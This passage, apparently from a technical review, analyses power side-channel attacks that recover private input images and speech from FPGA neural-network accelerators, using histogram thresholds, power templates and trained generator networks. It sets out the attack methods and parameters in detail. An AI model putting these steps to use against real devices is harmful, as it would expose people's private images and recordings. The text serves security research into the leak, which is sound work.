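Other chips have built-in voltage sensors. Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack by O'Flynn and Dewar on a microcontroller that separates trusted from untrusted software. The untrusted program triggered an encryption in the trusted part and used the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter to sample the core voltage during the encryption. The samples were enough for an analysis that recovers the encryption key, and the attack needed no second tenant or external probe.

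## Recovering the outline of an image by passive measurement

A passive attacker who has one power value for each clock cycle can use low values to find the cycles with little switching activity. Wei and colleagues' method, which they call background detection, treats these cycles as plain background and all others as part of an object, producing a black-and-white silhouette of the picture. The attacker does not need to see the network's output.

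### Placing the threshold

The difficulty lies in deciding how much power counts as low. Wei and colleagues found no clear gap between quiet and busy cycles in their measurements. They assumed that background cycles cluster at low values, while foreground cycles spread thinly over a wide range. If so, a histogram of the power values should have a peak near the low end and then drop steeply. The attack places the threshold at that drop:

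1. Sort the cycles by power into bins of equal width B, and count the cycles in each bin.
2. Compare each bin with the one below it, and find the largest fall in the count. The power at which this fall occurs is the threshold.
3. Label every cycle below the threshold as background and every other cycle as foreground.
4. Arrange the labels in rows of the same length as the rows of the image.

As a formula, the threshold is

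P_T = argmax over P of [ C(P − B) − C(P) ]

where C(P) is the number of cycles in the bin that starts at P, and "argmax" means the value of P that makes the bracket largest. The invented histogram below shows how this works for an image of 784 pixels, with bins 0.1 wide.

| Power (arbitrary units) | Cycles | Fall from previous bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 50 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 120 | −70 |
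| 0.3 to 0.4 | 170 | −50 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 190 | −20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 62 | 128 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 45 | 17 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 31 | 7 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 25 | 6 |
| above 1.0 (all remaining bins) | 53 | – |

The count falls most sharply at 0.5, so the attacker labels the 530 cycles below 0.5 as background and the other 254 as foreground. The real histograms had a similar shape, and the rule also gave a threshold of 0.5 for the example image that Wei and colleagues show.

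The rule was checked against every threshold from 0.1 to 3.0, in steps of 0.1, using the power traces of two kernels. Recognition accuracy was highest at 0.5 for one kernel and 0.3 for the other, so the rule comes close to the best setting without using the original image. A threshold that is too low leaves patches of background in the foreground, but one that is too high does more harm because it erases parts of the pen strokes. Once the power values are ready, producing the silhouette takes about a hundredth of a second.

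### Results on handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 500 images chosen at random from the MNIST test set. They used two versions of a four-layer binarised network that differed only in the size of the first-layer kernels. Both versions classified more than 99% of the original test images correctly. The researchers recorded a trace for each of the 64 kernels, but the attack uses only one trace per image.

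| First-layer kernel | Pixel-level accuracy | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 74.6% | 64.6% |

With 500 images, the recognition figures could vary by about four percentage points either way by chance, so chance does not explain the 17-point difference between the two kernels. The larger kernel does worse because it thickens strokes more and closes wider gaps.

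The number of mislabelled pixels gives a rough estimate of how much the attack thickened the digits. According to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014), an MNIST image has 150 non-zero pixels on average. The attack mislabelled about 108 of the 784 pixels with the smaller kernel and 199 with the larger one. If nearly all of these were background pixels near a stroke, the recovered digits covered about 260 and 350 pixels, so the larger kernel more than doubled the digit's area.

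An attacker could probably avoid some of this thickening. The thick digits suggest that Wei and colleagues labelled one pixel per cycle, but a quiet cycle is evidence about every pixel in its window, so the attacker could mark the whole window as background. A background pixel beside a stroke usually also lies in a window that does not touch the stroke, so it would still be marked correctly. Only gaps too narrow to hold a complete window would stay filled. However, mistaking a single busy cycle for a quiet one would then erase nine pixels instead of one.

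Thickening affects some digits more than others. With the 3 × 3 kernel, recognition was below average for 3, 7 and 9. With the 5 × 5 kernel, it fell sharply for 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the classifier often misclassified these digits as 8. An 8 fills more of the image than most digits, so a thickened 1 can resemble it. With only about 50 images of each digit, small differences between digits may be due to chance.

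The classifier seemed to recognise 8s well, identifying about 90% of them even with the larger kernel. But an attacker sees only the classifier's answer, and 8 was the least reliable answer. If half of the roughly 170 misclassified images of other digits were labelled 8, only about a third of the images labelled 8 would actually show an 8.

The classifier was trained on ordinary digits. An attacker could instead train one on MNIST images thickened in software, without using the victim's chip. This would probably reduce the confusion with 8, so the recognition figures may understate what a passive attacker can learn.

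The choice of kernel made almost no difference to recognition accuracy. In the threshold test, the best results for the two kernels were 81.6% and 81.8%, a difference of one image in 500. This fits the explanation of the leak, in which unchanged pixels cause no switching whatever the weights are. The weights affect only how much power a busy cycle draws, and the attack only has to detect that the cycle was busy. Wei and colleagues compared just two kernels, both from a binarised network, where every weight is +1 or −1. Kernels with more varied weights might differ more, particularly if some weights are close to zero.

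### Comparison with a blank image

Most of an MNIST image is black, so a pixel-level accuracy of 86.2% is less impressive than it sounds. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels per image, which leaves 81% of the image black. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives an average of 81.3%. Much of the black area comes from the way the data set's makers prepared it. According to the data set's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, they scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels and placed it in a 28 × 28 image. The area outside the box is 49% of the image and is blank whatever the digit.

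Labeling every pixel as background, without measuring anything, would therefore score about 81%. The attack scores only five percentage points higher than this with the 3 × 3 kernel, and six points lower with the 5 × 5 kernel.

The silhouettes from the 5 × 5 kernel had more wrong pixels than blank images would, but a classifier still recognized 64.6% of them. It would be right about 10% of the time on blank images, because it assigns them all the same label. Most of the errors in the silhouettes made the strokes thicker, which often leaves a digit legible, whereas a blank image is missing every pixel of the digit.

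The threshold test shows the same problem with pixel-level accuracy. As the threshold rose and strokes disappeared, pixel-level accuracy fell only from its peak of about 85.6% to 83.3%, while recognition accuracy dropped sharply. An attacker who tuned the method by pixel-level accuracy alone would hardly notice that the digits were disappearing.

### Pictures with a plain background

Background detection works only if the picture has a large, uniform background. In a photograph of a street or a crowded room, neighbouring pixels nearly always differ, so almost every cycle is busy and no silhouette appears. A small plain area is not enough, because the threshold rule needs a visible peak in the histogram. If only 40 of 784 cycles were quiet and they fell into four bins, each bin would gain about ten cycles. In a histogram like the one above, a foreground bin's count could vary by nearly that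 much by chance.

Méndez Real and Salvador point out that MNIST suits the method especially well for this reason, and that it is still unclear how well the method works on messy backgrounds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but note that some private images, such as X-rays and ultrasound scans, have plain backgrounds.

They tried one such image, a side view of a breast from the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, a public collection of X-rays. They reduced it to 168 × 84 pixels and attacked it with both methods. Background detection largely preserved the shape of the breast. The second method used a power template built from MNIST digits, and the image it produced became gradually lighter from the edge of the breast towards the centre, as the original does.

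The demonstration shows that the leak extends beyond handwritten digits, and that a template built from one kind of image can reveal some shading in another. But it used a single picture, and Wei and colleagues judged both results by eye, without giving a score. They suggest that an attacker could use the outline to tell which organ a scan shows. That would matter for a service that handles many kinds of scan, but someone attacking a breast-screening service would already know the organ. The sensitive information there is whether the tissue looks healthy. An outline leaves out the tissue's texture, and Wei and colleagues do not report that either recovered image showed a lesion or other sign of disease.

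### Outlines from an on-chip sensor

Moini and colleagues applied the same idea to readings from a voltage sensor on the victim's FPGA. They also used a histogram, but set the threshold where the count fell over several neighbouring bins instead of at the single largest drop. In their bench test, the count fell over five bins just below 2 millivolts.

The main difference is the number of measurements. Wei and colleagues needed one trace per image, thanks to an amplifier and a fast oscilloscope. The on-chip sensor is much coarser, so Moini and colleagues averaged many traces of the same image and kernel. Moini, Tian and colleagues, in *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*, the shorter first version of the work, give the normalised cross-correlation between the recovered and original images for one laboratory board, the ZCU104:

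| Traces averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 |

Averaging N traces reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so the noise at 3,000 traces is about 5.5 times smaller than at 100. The gains are much smaller after the first 500 traces. By then, much of the remaining difference probably comes from the thickened strokes and the loss of grey levels, which averaging cannot correct.

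The longer paper adds a final step that removes stray specks from the silhouette. It uses the Rudin–Osher–Fatemi method, which replaces the silhouette f with the image u that minimises

Σ|∇u| + (λ/2) Σ(u − f)²

The first sum adds up the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and the second adds up the squared differences between the new image and the silhouette. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. An isolated speck has a lot of edge for very few pixels, so the method tends to remove specks but keeps solid strokes. The shades of grey in the cleaned image come from the smoothing and carry no information about the grey levels of the victim's picture.

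This step raised the correlation from 0.745 to 0.791 with 3,000 traces on the ZCU104, and from 0.671 to 0.716 with 6,000 traces on an Amazon F1 cloud machine. Moini and colleagues report the higher values as 79% and 72% in their summary.

The 79% measures how closely one recovered picture, of a handwritten 6, matches its original. The 81.6% recognition accuracy in the oscilloscope attack is the share of 500 recovered pictures that a classifier labelled correctly, so the two figures are not comparable. Moini and colleagues recovered images of all ten digits and considered them recognisable, but did not run a classifier on them.

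A higher correlation also does not always mean a more legible picture. For a black-and-white 6 with 125 white pixels, an attack that recovers all of them but adds 75 more around the strokes has a correlation of 0.74, though the digit may still be easy to read. An attack that fills a 12-pixel hole in the loop but gets everything else right has a correlation of 0.95, though the picture has lost the feature that makes it a 6. Correlation does avoid the weakness of pixel-level accuracy, because a blank image has no variation and so gets no score.

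Méndez Real and Salvador doubt that a victim would process the same picture as often as the attack requires. A camera that takes 30 frames per second would need to film a motionless scene for 100 seconds to supply 3,000 copies. However, the network passes each image through the line buffer 64 times, once per kernel, and the same cycles should be quiet in every pass. Moini and colleagues used only the first pass. Averaging all 64 could considerably reduce the number of repeated images needed, if the noise differs from pass to pass.

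The repeated images also don't have to be identical. To imitate camera noise, Moini and colleagues made 6,000 versions of the 6, flipping the last bit of each pixel with a probability of 40%. The correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 on the ZCU104 and from 0.76 to 0.73 on the VCU118, another laboratory board. In any one version, the background is a random mix of 0s and 1s, so few cycles are truly quiet, and an attacker with a single trace would have to work with that noise. But the mix changes between versions, so over thousands of traces it adds about the same amount of power to every background cycle.

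In another test, they replaced the black background with a constant grey level and averaged 6,000 traces for each level. The correlations after noise removal were:

| Background value | ZCU104 | VCU118 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The digit stayed recognisable throughout, so the background has to be uniform but does not have to be black. It is less clear why an imperceptible change from 0 to 1 degrades the result so much on the ZCU104 when a further change to 50 does no more harm. Padding may be part of the reason. The network's first layer produces an output as large as its input, so the accelerator presumably surrounds the image with zeros, and a nonzero background then creates an edge along the border.

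An attacker with space on the FPGA can also make the signal easier to read. Moini and colleagues added 50,000 ring oscillators to the VCU118 to draw a heavy, steady current, because earlier research had found that small voltage changes are easier to detect under such a load. The recovered digits looked clearer with the oscillators running.

Pictures of clothing were harder to recover in full. Moini and colleagues tried a coat, a dress, a pullover and a T-shirt from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images the same size as the digits. On both laboratory boards, the outline of each garment was recognisable, but the texture inside it was missing. A coat and a pullover can have nearly the same outline, so an attacker may need the texture to tell them apart.

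## Recovering pixel values with a power template

A silhouette shows where pixels change but not how bright they are. To recover grey levels, an attacker has to work backwards from the power drawn in a cycle to the pixels that caused it. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each cycle depends on a patch of 12 pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible patches is

256¹² = 2⁹⁶ ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁸

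There are about 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible patches, too many for any computer to try for every cycle. (Wei and colleagues print 7.9 × 10²⁹, which is ten times too high.) A single power value also could not identify the right patch, because a vast number of patches produce the same value.

The profiling attacker narrows the search by measuring each patch under several kernels instead of one, and by considering only patches that occurred in images they had already run through the accelerator.

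### One patch under several kernels

The convolution unit processes each patch once per kernel. The window registers change in the same way every time, but the adders compute different sums. The table compares two patches, each with three identical rows. Kernel A's weights are all +1, and kernel B has columns of +1, −1 and +1.

| Pixels in each row | Register bits that change | Output bits that change, kernel A | Output bits that change, kernel B |
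|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 200 | 9 | 4 (total goes from 0 to 600) | 4 (0 to 600) |
| 0, 0, 200, 200 | 9 | 6 (600 to 1,200) | 4 (600 to 0) |

Both patches give the same register and output counts under kernel B but different counts under kernel A. Other pairs match under A and differ under B, so each extra kernel rules out some possible patches.

Wei and colleagues collect the power values for one patch in a list called the power feature vector. They used nine of the 64 kernels because nine gave enough precision. But nine values cannot identify one patch among all those possible. If an attacker could distinguish 100 power levels for each kernel, there would be at most 10¹⁸ different vectors, and on average about 80 billion possible patches would share each vector. The attack is feasible only because real pictures contain a tiny fraction of the possible patches.

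### Building the template

For every clock cycle of every profiling image, the attacker stores the 12 pixels of the patch with its nine power values, one from each kernel's trace. These pairs make up the power template.

Wei and colleagues built their power template from 300 MNIST images, which required 2,700 traces. At 784 cycles per image, the template would hold about 235,000 entries. It took up around 44 megabytes, which is roughly enough for 21 eight-byte numbers per entry.

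The method never uses the values of the weights, although Méndez Real and Salvador classify it as an attack that requires knowledge of the network's parameters. It does require the accelerator to hold the same weights during profiling and during the attack. If the operator retrained the network in between, processing the same patch would draw different power and the attacker would have to build a new template.

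### Finding candidates

When the victim's image arrives, the attacker has nine power values for each cycle and looks for similar vectors in the template. Wei and colleagues collect many candidate patches for each cycle and choose among them later. They say that simply taking the patch with the closest vector often fails because the template contains too few samples.

To do this, they split the nine values into three groups of three. Within each group, they add up the absolute differences between the measured powers ρ′ and the stored powers ρ:

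distance = Σ |ρᵢ − ρ′ᵢ|

where i runs over the three kernels in the group. Every patch with a distance below a threshold δ becomes a candidate for that group. The final candidate set is the intersection of the three sets, which contains only the patches that pass in every group.

If δ is 1.0, the rule keeps an entry with group distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 but rejects one with distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, even though the second has a smaller total distance. It therefore tolerates moderate errors spread across the kernels but not a large mismatch in one group. Wei and colleagues define the sets as containing patches rather than individual recordings, so a patch that occurs several times in the profiling images can pass the threshold in each group through a different recording. This makes the search more tolerant of noise for common patches.

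The table gives their averages over all cycles for groups of three. The last two columns show how far the best candidate was from the true patch.

| δ | Candidates from one group | Candidates after intersection | Distance of best candidate, one group | Distance of best candidate, after intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 325 | 48 | 153 | 155 |
| 0.2 | 787 | 170 | 90 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 2,447 | 715 | 48 | 68 |
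| 1.0 | 5,890 | 1,571 | 34 | 56 |

With a small δ, many cycles have no match at all. A larger δ adds better candidates but also many more bad ones. Intersection removes most of the bad ones but sometimes also the best one, so the distance in the last column is higher than in the one before it. Wei and colleagues also tried four groups of two, leaving out the ninth kernel. At a δ of 1.0, this left 2,223 candidates with a best distance of 67, worse on both counts than groups of three.

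They chose groups of three and a δ of 1.0, which leaves an average of 1,571 candidates per cycle, less than 1% of the template. Calculating the distances in the table requires the true pixels, which an attacker does not have for the victim's image. The attacker could tune δ on their own images instead.

### Making overlapping patches agree

Away from the border, each pixel belongs to 12 patches, one for each cycle it affects. The correct patches all contain the same value for that pixel, while wrong candidates usually disagree. The attacker therefore chooses one candidate per cycle so that the total disagreement is as small as possible:

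minimise Σ Var{ p_c(x) : c ∈ C(x) }

The sum runs over every pixel x in the image. C(x) is the set of cycles whose patches include x, p_c(x) is the value of that pixel in the candidate chosen for cycle c, and Var is the variance of those values.

The invented example below has two neighbouring cycles, and its one row of pixels represents three identical rows. The first cycle covers columns 1 to 4 and the second covers columns 2 to 5. Each cycle has two candidates that flip the same number of register bits (eight per row in the first cycle, 16 in the second), so the attacker could plausibly confuse them.

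| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pixels | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| First cycle, candidate A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | – |
| First cycle, candidate B | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | – |
| Second cycle, candidate C | – | 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Second cycle, candidate D | – | 255 | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Average of all candidates | 0 | 64 | 128 | 191 | 128 |

B and C agree in all three shared columns, so their total variance is 0. A and C disagree in one column, which gives a variance of 16,256. A and D disagree in two columns, and B and D disagree in all three. The attacker therefore picks B and C and recovers the stroke exactly. Averaging the candidates instead blurs the sharp stroke into grey.

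A real image has 784 cycles. With 1,571 candidates for each, the number of possible selections has about 2,500 digits, so Wei and colleagues use a greedy search that makes the best available choice at each step:

1. Pick a cycle at random and place one of its candidates in an empty image.
2. Find the unused cycle whose patch overlaps most with the pixels already filled in.
3. Add the candidate for that cycle that comes closest to the existing pixels in the overlap.
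4. Continue until every cycle has a candidate, then calculate the total variance.
5. Repeat the process from each of the other candidates for the starting cycle, and keep the selection with the lowest variance.

Each pixel's final value is the average of its values in the chosen patches. The search requires roughly two billion candidate comparisons. A bad choice near the start can lead to bad choices later, and trying every candidate for the starting cycle reduces this risk but does not remove it.

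Low variance also does not prove that an image is correct. An all-black image has zero variance, so the search would select it if every candidate set included the black patch. The power measurements have to rule out the black patch for the busy cycles before the search begins.

### Results on 200 digits

Wei and colleagues tested the template on the remaining 200 of the 500 images from their passive experiment, with the same two networks and the same classifier. The table shows recognition accuracy, with the passive results for comparison.

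| First-layer kernel | Passive outline | Template, overlapping patches matched | Template, candidates averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 81.6% | 89.8% | 15% |
| 5 × 5 | 64.6% | 79% | 10% |

The abstract of the 2018 paper reports a recognition accuracy of "up to 89%". This is the 89.8% in the table, which is for a profiling attacker and the smaller kernel. With only 200 images, chance alone could shift the measured accuracy by about four percentage points.

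Profiling helps more with the larger kernel, where the outlines from the passive attack were thickest. Some of the improvement may come from the classifier, which is better suited to greyscale reconstructions than to thickened silhouettes.

The two ways of using the template differ far more in recognition than in pixel error. On a scale of 0 to 255, the average pixel-level distance was 1.65 grey levels with matching and 2.98 with plain averaging. Both figures are low because most of the image is black background, which either method recovers almost perfectly. The errors fall mainly on the strokes, but the calculation averages them over all 784 pixels. Wei and colleagues explain that plain averaging fails to reconstruct the digit at critical points, especially at the edges of strokes, where its errors are also largest in the example above.

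This explanation accounts for the direction of the result but perhaps not its size. An average distance of 2.98 adds up to about 2,340 grey levels over the whole image, the same as turning nine white pixels black. Spread over the 150 or so non-zero pixels of a typical digit, the error averages about 16 levels per pixel. A good classifier should cope with errors that small, yet accuracy fell to between 10% and 15%, little better than guessing.

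The program may have calculated the distance differently from the printed formula. If it took the square root of the sum of squared errors and then divided by 784, the typical (root-mean-square) errors per pixel would be 46 and 83 levels. An all-black picture would also have an error of about 83 if the 150 missing pixels had a typical level of 190. This calculation would fit the collapse in recognition much better than the printed formula, but it is a conjecture.

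Building the template took 215.6 seconds, finding candidates for one victim image took 157.2 seconds, and reconstructing the image took 43.2 seconds. The first figure evidently excludes measurement, since recording and processing the 2,700 profiling traces, at nearly 12 seconds each, would take almost nine hours. An attack on one image, with nine traces, would take about five minutes including measurement.

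### Templates for secret keys

Template attacks come from cryptography. Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, in *Template Attacks*, introduced them in 2002 as a way to extract a key from very few measurements, sometimes only one. Their attacker has a programmable device identical to the target. For each possible value of a small part of the key, the attacker records about 1,000 traces and calculates the mean signal and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the noise at different moments varies together. To test a value against a new trace, they subtract its mean signal and calculate how probable the remaining noise n is:

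p(n) = exp(−½ nᵀΣ⁻¹n) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σ|)

where N is the number of moments measured. The value with the highest probability is the best guess. In a test on the RC4 cipher with ten deliberately similar key bytes, this identified the correct byte 99.3% of the time from a single trace. An earlier version that treated the moments as independent had error rates of up to 35% for pairs of similar keys.

Wei and colleagues' template is much simpler. It stores individual measurements instead of modelling the noise, and its distance measure weights all nine kernels equally. A key byte has only 256 values, so an attacker can record each one a thousand times, but doing this for all the patches of an image is impossible.

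Both attacks discard candidates in stages. Chari and colleagues keep a few candidates for the first key byte, combine each with all 256 values of the second, and discard again. A cipher makes this easier because it magnifies small differences between keys as the computation proceeds, so a nearly correct key soon becomes easy to rule out. Convolution doesn't magnify differences this way, so a nearly correct patch can remain a candidate until the end.

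A nearly correct patch is usually good enough to recover a picture, since a digit can remain legible when many of its pixels are slightly wrong. A cryptographic key, by contrast, has to be exactly right. Peng and Kuhn (2025), in *Adaptive template attack*, calculate that recovering a 16-byte key for the AES cipher even half the time requires 95.76% accuracy on each byte.

An attacker who wants a network's weights can also measure them over many runs, because they stay the same. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) built templates for a microcontroller from 50,000 profiling traces, then recovered one 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of attempts, using 171 traces with different known inputs. A private image may pass through the accelerator only once, so an attacker who wants its pixels has to rely on the different kernels for several measurements of each one.

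### Profiling and attacking the same board

Wei and colleagues profiled and attacked the same FPGA board, which matches their threat model of an insider who can use the target accelerator itself. An attacker who profiled a second copy of the product would face a harder task, because two chips of the same model do not draw exactly the same power.

In research on cryptographic keys, templates built on one chip often failed on another chip of the same model. Peng and Kuhn bought eight microcontrollers of one model from four distributors and built a template on each. Every template had a 100% success rate on its own chip, but when templates were used on different chips, the rate was 0% in 30 of the 56 pairings. They then adjusted the templates using traces from the target chip, without knowing the secret values behind those traces, and 49 of the 56 pairings reached 100%.

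*Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) points out that most profiling studies use only one device, and estimates that this can easily exaggerate an attack's efficiency tenfold. It cites an attack on wireless keyboards that succeeded 100% of the time on the profiled keyboard but 28% of the time on another. *Template Attacks on Different Devices* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014) also warns that testing an attack on the same device used for profiling can miss practical problems.

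These figures do not translate directly into recognition accuracy, since an image can still be recognizable with errors that would make a key unusable. An attacker recovering images could also correct for a simple difference between chips. If one chip drew 10% more power than another in every cycle, for example, the attacker could compare the power of typical busy cycles on both and rescale the template. Differences that varied from kernel to kernel would be harder to correct. Wei and colleagues did not try a second board, so it is unclear how much of the 89.8% accuracy would remain on one.

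### Profiling with the same kind of image

The profiling and test images also came from the same data set. Every candidate is a piece of a profiling image, so the attacker essentially assembles the victim's digit from pieces of other people's digits. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the images' close resemblance let them achieve high accuracy with relatively little profiling.

A template for handwritten digits also needs unusually few patches. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each patch contains 12 pixels. If every pixel were black or white, there would be only 2¹² = 4,096 different patches, and 235,000 entries could easily cover the common ones. With a 5 × 5 kernel, each patch contains 30 pixels, and there would be about a billion different patches, which may be one reason the larger kernel gave worse results. The soft grey edges of MNIST strokes increase both numbers, but far less than the full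 range of greys in a photograph would.

Processing a patch uses the same power whatever picture the patch comes from, so Wei and colleagues argue that a template need not depend on the data set. However, the template still has to contain a similar patch. Their only test on another kind of image was the single mammogram, and the digit template partly recovered its shading.

A profiling attacker can choose the inputs, so they could design images that cover a wider range of patches than digits do. Wei and colleagues did not test this or report how accuracy changes with the number of profiling images.

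Colour makes the problem much larger because a 3 × 3 kernel applied to red, green and blue channels depends on 36 values per cycle, which gives about 5 × 10⁸⁶ combinations. Wei and colleagues expect an attacker to need more data for colour images, or when no profiling images similar to the victim's are available. They suggest compressing the power vectors and patches with principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing the number of variables, and using machine learning to choose the candidates.

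The attacker also needs a separate power value for each kernel. The accelerator in the experiment processed its kernels one after another, so a single run on the victim's image could in principle supply all nine passes, or about 1.6 million samples at the oscilloscope's sampling rate. But the attacker must know which kernel each pass belongs to. If the accelerator processed its kernels in a random order, the attacker could not match the victim's power vectors to the template.

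## Reconstructing inputs with trained neural networks

A power template works only if the attacker knows how the line buffer moves pixels, so an accelerator with a different layout would need a new analysis. Starting in 2023, researchers replaced the template with a neural network that takes a power trace and outputs a complete image. The attacker runs known images through a copy of the accelerator, records the traces, and trains the network to turn each trace back into its image.

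The attacker no longer needs a model of the leak, because the network can use any feature of the trace that varies with the input. This variation can come from registers that receive the same pixel twice, multipliers that switch less when a pixel is 0, and later layers, which also switch differently for different inputs. These attacks exploit data-dependent switching in general, so a good reconstruction does not show how much the reuse of equal pixels contributed.

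Other kinds of chip are vulnerable to similar methods. Pankner and colleagues used a generative network on electromagnetic traces from the Edge TPU. *PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on chips that compute inside their memory. That attack used only simulated traces, according to *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026).

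### The generator in *Power2Picture*

*Power2Picture* (Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to train such a network on readings from an FPGA's own voltage sensors. Meyers, a co-author, reproduces the work in a 2026 doctoral thesis.

Huegle and colleagues adapted their design from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random noise into images and a second network classifies images as real or generated. They kept only the generator and gave it a power trace instead of noise. Two layers of 128 neurons condense the trace. A third layer expands the result to 12,544 values, which form 256 grids of 7 × 7, and three further layers combine and enlarge these grids into one 28 × 28 image. All information from the trace passes through 128 numbers, far fewer than the image's 784 pixels, so in practice the generator has to rely on regularities in the training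 images.

During training, the generator tries to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far its image g is from the original o:

loss = MSE(g, o) + MSE(∂g/∂x, ∂o/∂x) + MSE(∂g/∂y, ∂o/∂y)

MSE is the mean squared error. The second and third terms compare the image gradients, which are the differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels. Huegle and colleagues report that these terms significantly improved the recovered images.

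A row of four pixels with original values 0, 0, 1, 1 shows why. A blurred guess of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a mean squared error of 0.056, and a faded guess of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 has a mean squared error of 0.063, so the blurred guess scores better on the first term alone. The differences between neighbouring pixels are 0, 1, 0 in the original, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ in the blurred guess and 0, 0.5, 0 in the faded one. Adding the mean squared error of these differences gives a total of 0.28 for the blurred guess and 0.15 for the faded guess, so the faded guess, which keeps the sharp edge, now scores better.

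### Changing the board, the weights and the pictures

Huegle and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small image classifier. They turned it into an FPGA circuit with FINN, a public framework for building accelerators, and did not adapt the circuit to suit the attack. They used the standard MNIST split of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

In the main experiment, the attacker trained the generator on traces from one PYNQ-Z1 board and attacked a second board of the same model. The second board sat in a climate chamber, and Huegle and colleagues recompiled its design, which changed where the circuits lay on the chip.

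LeNet rounds its input pixels to fewer levels, so one generator was trained to reproduce the rounded images and another to reproduce the originals. The table gives the recognition accuracy for both. The "originals" column gives a classifier's accuracy on the test images themselves.

| Images and victim | Originals | Generator trained on rounded images | Generator trained on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
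| MNIST, PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, PYNQ-Z1, 0 °C | 98.7% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, PYNQ-Z1, retrained victim | 98.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PYNQ-Z1 | 88.0% | 53.0% | 65.0% |
| MNIST, ZCU104, different board | 98.9% | 55.1% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, ZCU104, same board | 98.9% | 73.0% | 67.2% |

Temperature had little effect. On the PYNQ-Z1, changing boards cannot have lowered the result much either, because 96.4% is already close to the 98.7% for the original images. This is encouraging for an attacker, but it comes from one pair of boards, and Peng and Kuhn found that results can differ greatly between pairs of microcontrollers.

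The larger ZCU104 was much harder to attack. Even on the board used for profiling, recognition was 26 points lower than for the originals. Huegle and colleagues think this is because the sensor readings vary over a much narrower range on the ZCU104 than on the PYNQ-Z1. Recognition fell another 18 points on a different board, though part of that drop may come from recompiling the design. A weak signal probably makes small differences between chips matter more, which would explain why changing boards did so much more harm on the ZCU104.

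Retraining the victim network from different random starting weights reduced recognition by less than four points, whereas an attacker using a power template would have had to build a new one. The generator may have still worked because much of the information it uses does not depend on the exact weights. A black pixel causes little switching in a multiplier whatever the weight, and the retrained network has the same layers, which process the image on the same schedule.

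Meyers's conference poster, *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, describes the method as "weight-agnostic" and as needing only a single trace. One retrained digit classifier is weak evidence that the method works regardless of the weights. Needing only one trace is a real advance, because Moini and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of traces of the same image to recover a silhouette.

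On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier correctly identified 65% of the recovered images, compared with 88% of the originals. Most of the additional errors involve garments of similar shape. Accuracy on pullovers fell by 38.9 points, and the classifier often mistook them for shirts or coats. Accuracy on bags and ankle boots, which have more distinctive outlines, fell by only 11 points each. The generator evidently recovers shape better than texture, as the silhouette attack did.

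### Speech

*Talking Traces* (Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori, 2026) applied the method to sound. It attacked two networks that recognise 35 spoken words in one-second clips from a public collection with 2,618 speakers. One network takes the raw waveform, which has 8,000 samples. The other takes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Each spectrogram has 80 × 81 values, about eight times as many as an MNIST image.

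In the attacker's network, an encoder condenses the trace to 256 numbers and a decoder expands them into a spectrogram. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture step by step, can then refine the result. Reibold and colleagues added one term to the loss from *Power2Picture*. This term compares a speech classifier's internal responses to the original and recovered spectrograms.

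The main measure of the results was recognition accuracy, with the victim's own network as the classifier. That network recognises 92.2% of the original spectrograms, compared with 2.9% for random guessing. The table shows the results for spectrograms recovered from a single trace and from the average of ten traces.

| Board | Traces per clip | Without diffusion | With diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
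| PYNQ-Z2 | 1 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 10 | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| ZCU104 | 1 | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| ZCU104 | 10 | 68.9% | 73.8% |

The figures may slightly overstate the attack's success, because the extra loss term rewards spectrograms that do well on a classifier similar to the one used for scoring. Reibold and colleagues also converted the spectrograms back into sound and report that a listener can often make out the word, but they give no results from a listening test.

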